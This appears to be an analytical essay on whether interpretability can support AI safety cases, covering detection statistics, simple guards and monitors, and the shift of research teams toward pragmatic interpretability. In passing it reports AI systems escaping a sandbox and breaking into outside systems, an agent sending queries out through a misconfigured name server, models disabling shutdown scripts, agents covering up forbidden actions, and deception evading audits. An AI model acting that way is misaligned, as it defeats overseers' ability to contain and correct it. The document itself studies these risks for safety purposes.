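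Anthropic has since tried making a safety case for a real model. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The report took six months and information from hundreds of people, and its 60 pages cover nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman found the usual division of arguments into capability, alignment and control inadequate for today's models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. It is therefore becoming harder to argue that a model is unable to cause harm, so safety cases have to rely more on other kinds of argument.

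### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. For alignment training, the developers check the data and repair training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could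 invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI should start a plan to pause every affected run.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

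A developer could meet all these requirements without examining the model's activations. OpenAI does assess how easy a model is to monitor, and gives the example of a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. Reading that text is a black-box method that needs no theory of the network, but it works only as long as the model keeps writing down what it intends to do.

### Showing that something is absent

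Researchers can support the claim that a model has no plan to commit sabotage only by showing that their search would have found one. This is difficult when their explanation of the model is incomplete. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

An analysis might explain 30% of a model's computation and find nothing dangerous. If a dangerous mechanism sits in one place and is equally likely to be anywhere, the analysis had a 30% chance of finding it. If the mechanism has five parts in unrelated places, and inspectors could recognise it from any one of them, the chance rises to 83%. But if they would need to see all five parts, the chance is about 0.2%. The explained 30% is also unlikely to be a random sample, because researchers tend to explain the easiest parts first. A safety case that cites a coverage figure therefore also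 needs an argument about where a dangerous mechanism would be and how much of it inspectors would need to see.

Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (May 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He argues that people who favour internal methods hold them to a lower standard than behavioural tests, though they are right that a deceptive model can fake good behaviour. Interpretability tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no correct answer to compare their explanations with. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their tidier mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would be among the tidier mechanisms but "can't say for sure". Models may also become harder to interpret if developers train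 them against interpretability checks.

He suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Without a breakthrough, he expects neither internal nor black-box methods to achieve this for systems far more intelligent than people. He is not very confident of this, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

One commenter proposed a way to avoid having to prove that the unexplained part of a model is harmless. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only the part they understood. Another commenter replied that no published explanation captured more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. A further reply pointed out that SAE reconstructions preserve exact numerical values, which could carry information that the features' labels don't cover. Many rules that each make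 sense could also combine to produce unexpected results. At present, a model reduced to its explained parts would also be far less capable than the original.

### What a clean search is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before anyone looks, that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. A search finds 90% of such mechanisms and raises a false alarm on 5% of the models that have none. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are not. The search misses 10 of the dangerous ones and correctly clears 855 of the others, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

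10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

To get this down to 0.1%, the search would have to find more than 99.1% of dangerous mechanisms. Eliminating false alarms would hardly help, since the result would still be 10 in 910, or 1.1%.

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting mechanisms in models and counting how many the search finds. The last column of the table gives the number of independent tests needed, with no misses, to support each rate with 95% confidence.

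| Dangerous mechanisms found | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | Tests to pass without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 11 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 29 |
| 99% | 0.12% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.012% | 2,995 |

The 56 models in *AuditBench* share 14 hidden behaviours, so if models with the same behaviour tend to pass or fail together, they are closer to 14 independent tests than 56. A perfect score on 14 tests would support a detection rate of only about 81%.

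Testing on more models with planted mechanisms would not fully solve the problem, because mechanisms that arise by accident may be harder to find, and nobody has a large collection of those to test against. If developers keep improving a search method on the same test models, its score will also rise faster than its ability to find new mechanisms.

The 10% starting figure is also a guess, and it matters just as much. The same search that finds 90% of mechanisms leaves a 0.1% chance of danger if the starting figure is 1%, and 9.5% if it is 50%. A developer can therefore claim 0.1% by arguing for a low starting figure instead of building a better search. That argument would have to rest on evidence from outside the search, such as knowledge of what the training rewarded, and an assessor should examine it as closely as the search.

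Nanda thinks interpretability can help even if it is no more accurate than other methods, provided it fails in different cases. If the two methods' errors were independent, a behavioural test as accurate as the search would catch nine of the ten dangerous models that the search missed, and the chance that a model is dangerous after two clean results would fall to about 0.12%. If the test caught only five, because mechanisms that are hard for one method to detect tend to be hard for the other, the chance would be about 0.6%.

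There is some reason to hope that behavioural testing and interpretability make different errors. A model that recognises a test can change its behaviour, but the recognition may still be visible in its activations. However, researchers would need enough models with planted mechanisms to observe many joint failures before they could measure how often both methods miss the same mechanism, and joint failures become rarer as the methods improve.

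### Trusting the safeguards instead

Conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby consider infeasible for trained networks. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they therefore propose trusting the network as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that guard against its mistakes. For example, an AI agent may propose a payment of any size if an ordinary program rejects every payment above a limit.

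A simple guard has a mathematical advantage that a second neural network lacks. Multiplying the failure rates of two components is unsafe if their failures are connected, as they were in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But a guard may be simple enough to have some chance of being perfect, meaning that it never fails. Littlewood and Rushby showed in earlier work that one can then write

chance of system failure ≤ chance that the model fails × chance that the guard is imperfect

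This bound already assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect guard fails every time the model does. If the model attempts something dangerous in one request in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the guard has a flaw, the chance that a dangerous action gets through on any given request is at most one in a million. The calculation holds only if the doubts about the model and the guard are unrelated. It also requires an estimate of how often the model fails, but that rate can be high enough to measure by testing.

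Guards this simple are hard to find for a general-purpose model. An ordinary program can check the size of a payment, but judging whether a chemistry answer is dangerous requires another trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same problem for self-driving cars, where a guard needs machine learning to recognise other vehicles.

Even a guard that only has to keep a model off the internet can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through an internal service for distributing software packages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured name server, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later,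 but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which shortens the delay after someone decides to stop a job but not the time it takes to decide.

Safeguards also become less restrictive as a model becomes more useful. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment. A safety case then needs stronger evidence about the model itself.

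Interpretability can also be part of the safeguards. Nanda suggests monitoring first with linear probes, which take little compute, and passing whatever they flag to a slower check that takes more. If a probe flagged 1% of responses, a language model could check only those, using a hundredth of the compute needed to check them all. But this second check would miss any dangerous response that the probe hadn't flagged, so developers would also have to run it on a random sample of the rest.

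### What regulators and governance researchers ask for

Current laws for leading AI models give developers considerable freedom to choose their evidence of safety. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Neither the California act nor the code requires developers to explain a model's mechanisms before releasing it.

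*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* lists eight requirements for audits of a model's internals. Experts in the relevant field, such as medicine, would define the safety properties. Technical auditors would find the circuits responsible for those properties, test them, and explain them in the experts' terms with an estimate of coverage. They would also check that any correction lasts and has no harmful side effects. The paper concludes that current methods fail to meet two of the requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully into the experts' concepts with measured coverage.

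Sengupta and colleagues want permanent logs that link a model's decisions to its circuits, and they want certifiers to repeat standard intervention tests on each new version. They also warn of "explanation theater", where a persuasive account satisfies an auditor but fails under scrutiny.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes turning safety claims into records that a computer can check before each release. Each record states a property, how it was measured, the result and the conditions under which it holds. A digital fingerprint ties the record to one exact version of the model, which would stop a developer from reusing an audit of an older model. But for one of Zhao's example properties, "the absence of deceptive circuits", a record that only marked the property as true would hide the most important uncertainty. It would also need to include the search's detection rate,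 the evidence for that rate and the probability, assumed before the search, that the model contains such circuits.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or refute. She worries that people are planning for outside auditors before there is an agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

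Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under pressure to let development continue, and their approval might only make dangerous models look respectable. He would rather restrict the use of AI in AI research now and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more hopeful about internal evidence, and includes how well developers can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether people lose control of it.

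Westover's objection is especially strong against a safety case that depends on a search of the model's internals finding nothing, because an assessor currently has no good way to check either the detection rate or the starting probability. Regulators could still require developers to state and defend both figures, and refuse approval when the defence is weak. Evidence that a model is dangerous would be easier to act on, but it also has to convince people outside the company. One commenter on Nanda's essay doubted that a developer could convince them without catching the model's misbehaviour in its outputs.

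## Is assurance the right aim for interpretability research?

Searching a model's internals can expose a problem much more easily than it can show that none exists. Some researchers therefore doubt that the field should aim for assurance at all. They discuss this in terms of a "theory of impact", meaning how a piece of research would make AI safer. For example, research on probes might produce a monitor that needs little compute, and a developer might then run it on every conversation and use it to stop an attack. If any of these steps fails, the research can fail to reduce risk even if it is excellent science.

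### Routes from understanding to safety

In 2022, Nanda published a list of 20 theories of impact for interpretability. Most of the important ones fall into five groups, which require very different amounts of understanding.

| Route | What people would do with the research | Understanding needed |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Check a finished model for dangerous aims | Partial to find a problem, near-complete to show that there is none |
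| Monitoring | Watch a model's activations while it works | Partial, if other safeguards catch what the monitor misses |
| Debugging | Trace bad behaviour to its cause and repair it | Partial to find a cause, near-complete to show that no other route to the behaviour remains |
| Better training | Use internal evidence to decide what to change in training | Partial, though models may learn to hide what the tools detect |
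| Basic science | Find general principles of how networks learn and compute | Varies, since a principle can hold without an account of every part |

Nanda distinguished a full audit from an audit for deception. He thought auditing for deception would be much easier, because researchers might recognise a relevant circuit after looking at random parts of a model. He saw it as a plan in case interpretability turned out to be harder than he hoped.

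Only the near-complete entries in the table would give an assessor grounds to rule something out. Researchers can give up on those entries and still have plenty of other work to do.

### Segerie's objections

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the French AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected most of Nanda's list. His main complaint is that other methods would probably work better for anything one wants to do with interpretability.

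One hope for interpretability is that it will help predict what future systems can do. Nanda's example was the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Models acquire these heads suddenly during training, which suggests that abilities can appear abruptly. Segerie replies that researchers could see the jump without looking inside the model, because they measured the loss regularly and tested whether the model could copy a random string of tokens. Interpretability added only the finding that the heads appeared at the same time. Researchers likewise noticed grokking before they worked out its mechanism. Segerie recommends reading the latest conference papers to predict the next generation of models.

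Segerie was just as doubtful about auditing for deception. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offered some way to combat deception, and Segerie put the field at level two. He thought that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would probably have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

He also quotes Hubinger's argument that audits could miss deception even with excellent tools, because a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when the auditors look. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, yet might still seize it if the chance came. This is a serious problem for the argument that sabotage must show up in a model's activations, because it may show up only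 once the opportunity arises. It is a smaller problem for monitoring, since a monitor is running at that moment.

Segerie is most confident in his criticism of enumerative safety, the plan to check every feature. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous guns. Worrying properties, such as an ability to hack or a model's awareness of its own situation, are high-level abilities with many ordinary ingredients. That awareness probably includes knowing the date, the user's location and what the user needs, and removing all of that would make the product worse. He also found little use in earlier efforts to label every neuron in image models, which had not changed how engineers make those models robust.

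Results since 2023 answer some of this. In its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used steering to make a safety test useful again after the model had learned to recognise it. Nanda's team at DeepMind later wrote that they could not think of another method they would expect to work better. But steering requires little understanding of mechanisms, and Segerie had already questioned whether it counts as interpretability. The audit is therefore good evidence that working with activations is useful, but it gives only weak support to reverse-engineering.

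His complaint that interpretability mostly explains things after the fact is also weaker than he suggests. Investigators explain air crashes after they happen, and aircraft became safer partly because regulators acted on their findings.

### Google DeepMind changes course

By mid-2025, Nanda had moved considerably closer to the critics' view. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded that July, he described interpretability as one useful safety tool among several and no longer expected it to reverse-engineer models fully. He had gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He thought a tool that picked up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be valuable, provided developers combined it with other safeguards.

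His team made this its official position on December 1, 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team had moved from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a near-complete account of a network, to pragmatic interpretability, which counts as successful if it helps with a concrete safety task, even when the understanding behind it is partial.

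One reason was that models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had once only theorised about, so there was more to study directly. The other was that the DeepMind team thought all the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding, and near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. The team guessed that these successes came from a network's tidier mechanisms, and that researchers had made little progress on the long tail of messy rules around them.

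The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mainly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. The scores improved, but perfect reconstruction was never likely, and nobody knew how much error would be acceptable for any particular purpose. The team learned far more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful prompts, where ordinary probes beat them. Attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from a model also went poorly. The team cut back its work on SAEs, though it still thought them useful for exploration.

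It concluded from this that each project should have a "North Star" and a "proxy task". The North Star is a problem that must be solved for advanced AI to go well, such as telling whether a misbehaving model has bad aims or is merely confused. Researchers can seldom study this problem directly, because it concerns future models. The proxy task is one they can measure on present models, and solving it would be real evidence of progress.

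The team's investigation of shutdown resistance shows how this works. Researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that if it asked for the next problem, it would be shut down before it had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked alarming. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it thought it had to stay on to finish the problems. They then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, and the model complied every time.

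An interpretability team had answered an important question without examining the model's internals. The team generally recommends trying prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probes before anything more elaborate. The result may not hold for every model. Palisade, a research group that studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

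The team answers "Maybe?" when asked whether this amounts to giving up. It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but its goal was always for advanced AI to go well, and it thinks the new approach serves that goal better. It doesn't want everyone else to stop reverse-engineering, which it says should be one bet among many.

### Gao's defence of the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal a few days later, speaking for himself and not for his team. His main argument is an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values while the program runs, but each run reveals little and can mislead. A debugger that lets the programmer inspect everything often exposes wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao thinks a full account of a network would help in the same way, especially when a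 scheming model and an honest one behave alike.

His other argument is that future systems may differ greatly from present ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

One researcher replied that the ambitious goal is either unattainable or hard to tell apart from the pragmatic one. If the goal is for one person to be able to answer any question about a model, it fails because models learn more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Giving the person unlimited time for each question and letting them look up only the relevant parts does not solve this, because they would still have to account for all the detail to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. If the goal is relaxed to accept good arguments that fall short of certainty, it is unclear how it differs from the pragmatic one,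 and even those arguments are hard to produce because networks contain backup components and attention heads that work against the right answer.

The second step in this reply does not always follow, because researchers can sometimes bound the effect of the rest of a network without understanding it. But nobody has useful bounds of this kind for leading models, so the reply holds for them in practice.

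The two sides also disagree less about what to do than their slogans suggest. The same researcher liked most of the ambitious projects and expected many of them to carry over better to very different AI systems. The DeepMind team said it would welcome a complicated method from ambitious research if the method demonstrably worked on an important task. The two sides still disagree about when to stop. Once a simple method solves the task, a pragmatic researcher moves on, but an ambitious one still wants to know why it worked, as an assessor often would.

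### Do proxy tasks mislead?

A critic of the DeepMind approach argued in 2026 that it combines the disadvantages of both camps. Tools that read a model's internals take more work than prompting, but pragmatic researchers still compare them with prompting. Projects succeed in this comparison if they improve a metric, whether or not they teach anyone how the model works. In principle the field would evaluate both understanding and useful results, but the critic expects the focus on useful results to crowd out understanding.

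The critic gives the natural language autoencoder as an example. Its descriptions can be false, and nobody can trace them to a particular part of an activation, so the critic concludes that it explains little and may also be a poor monitor.

That seems too harsh on the evidence so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the faulty training data that confirmed their account of why Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages, and they checked their other case studies with independent methods. An unreliable tool can still be a good source of leads if someone confirms each lead another way. Such a tool would be a bad basis for claiming that a model had no suspicious thoughts, because there would be no lead to confirm.

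The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss, and the DeepMind team shares it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Suppose a test set contains 100 lies, and in 95 of them the model first writes that it is going to lie. A detector that only looks for such announcements scores 95%. A second detector that catches 80% of both announced and unannounced lies scores 80%. A team that chooses by score will pick the first, even though it misses all the lies that matter, which are the ones the model doesn't announce.

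The team's answer is to keep challenging its own proxy tasks and to replace any that have drifted from the North Star. It adds that a proxy task can test understanding. The 2025 exercise in which teams searched for a planted objective did this, and any researcher can do it on a small scale by predicting what an intervention will do and then checking. Such predictions bring pragmatic work closest to what an assessor needs, as long as they concern inputs that were not used to form the explanation.

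Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which carried out the Sonnet 4.5 steering, relied less on objective tasks. According to the DeepMind team, the five researchers would start from an odd behaviour and try everything until they understood it. Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but little help during the investigation. The DeepMind team considers the group unusually successful and doubts that most researchers could work this way.

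### Anthropic's update of December 2026

A year after DeepMind, Anthropic moved in the same direction. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had been to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the past year, the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Amodei had set the company a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, which is now very close.

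Lindsey's first reason is that monitoring a model through its outputs and written reasoning may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters for Segerie's claim that other methods do each job better. In the shutdown case, the simplest method worked because Gemini wrote down what it was thinking, which Nanda told Wiblin was extraordinarily convenient and "very fragile". If models stop writing down the thoughts that matter, interpretability will compare more favorably with black-box methods even if it doesn't improve.

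The second reason is the need to investigate incidents, such as AI agents carrying out cyberattacks or trying to cover up forbidden actions, and to explain the causes in terms the public can follow. Lindsey reports that the team has put a lot of effort into these investigations.

The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's values, which is closer to prediction than to repair. It is continuing its basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training. The old agenda tried to build up understanding from a model's components, but some of the new work describes the model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. This brings Anthropic somewhat closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who had urged the field to start from high-level patterns.

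The shift away from full understanding has mixed consequences for assurance. Better monitors would be useful safeguards in a safety case, and a well-explained incident can lead to a specific repair. But neither gives an assessor a reason to think that a new model is free of kinds of problems nobody has seen before. Full understanding was attractive because it would have given that reason.

### What a wrong bet costs

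The most direct harm from interpretability research is false confidence. Nanda's favourite example is a well-known study in which David Bau's research group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have changed what it knew. Later work suggested that the old fact was still there and that the edit had added a much stronger one. When someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model also answered Rome. The study still showed something real about how facts spread through a model's answers, but anyone who took it as a way to delete facts would have been wrong.

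The same mistake could be dangerous with knowledge about weapons. "Unlearning" methods train a model to do badly on questions about a hazardous subject, and a developer might rely on them before releasing the weights to the public. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had unlearned material on cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone with the weights could probably recover it. In this case a behavioural test gave false confidence, and looking at individual neurons helped to correct it.

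Segerie worried more about what researchers were not doing. He wanted more of them to attack models with adversarial prompts, check whether models' answers are consistent, build small, deliberately deceptive models, and think through how deception would arise. He also feared that success in interpretability could do harm. If AI tools could turn GPT-4 into readable, modular code, people could use that code to build more capable systems, perhaps including self-improving ones.

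Nanda partly agrees about neglect. Interpretability had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years, and by 2025 he thought it was probably too popular compared with other safety research, although it still needed people. The DeepMind team finds it hard to judge whether ambitious interpretability is overcrowded, since many researchers talk about reverse-engineering but fewer may be doing it.

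If Cammarata is right that neurons were never badly tangled, the field spent years working on SAEs to solve a problem that mostly didn't exist. This would also weaken DeepMind's case for its pivot, because the disappointing results would be due more to a poor tool than to an impossible goal.

An opposing argument is that science can be valuable even when nobody can foresee its use. One commenter on the DeepMind announcement objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. The commenter thought safety researchers had become content with small reductions in risk and had stopped looking for anything that could solve the problem. A second commenter replied that the great majority of progress happens through small steps. A third pointed out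 that curiosity had also driven AI research and so helped to create the danger.

The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. Its argument is about what one more researcher should work on. Most people in the field already enjoy curiosity-driven work, so it probably gets more than its share. The team suggests exploring freely for about two weeks and then asking whether the findings make some real task easier. That rule is sensible for a researcher choosing among many small questions, but it would be a poor way to judge a programme that needs ten years before its parts fit together. The team does allow longer periods for research where feedback comes slowly.

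### Facts and deadlines

Experiments could settle several of these disagreements. Researchers can test whether internal tools catch planted problems that prompting misses, and repeat the test as models write down less of their reasoning. They can test whether labelled neurons can be combined to predict a whole model's behaviour, as Cammarata's optimism would require. They can also look for dangerous behaviour in DeepMind's long tail of messy rules. Partial understanding could support fairly strong claims if deception always depends on the tidy structure, but not if deception can arise from the tail.

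Whether present findings will carry over to future systems is also a factual question, but nobody can test it yet. The DeepMind team expects that if dangerous AI arrives soon, it will resemble today's language models. Gao's case for deep understanding is stronger if dangerous AI turns out to be different. The team replies that much of the field's existing work doesn't transfer well between systems either.

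Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts about networks, because they depend on how much time is left. Suppose near-complete understanding would remove half of the risk from advanced AI but has a 2% chance of being ready in time, while pragmatic work has an 80% chance of removing 5%. The expected reductions are 1% and 4%, so pragmatic work is the better choice. If ten more years would raise the chance of near-complete understanding to 20%, its expected reduction would be 10%, and it would become the better choice. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but two people who agree on how hard the problem is could favor different research for this reason.

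Different teams can pursue different aims, but strict assurance is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of work with a horizon of 6 to 18 months. If developers will one day need to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, some researchers have to work on that problem long before the results are useful. A delay in the arrival of dangerous systems would make their work more worthwhile.
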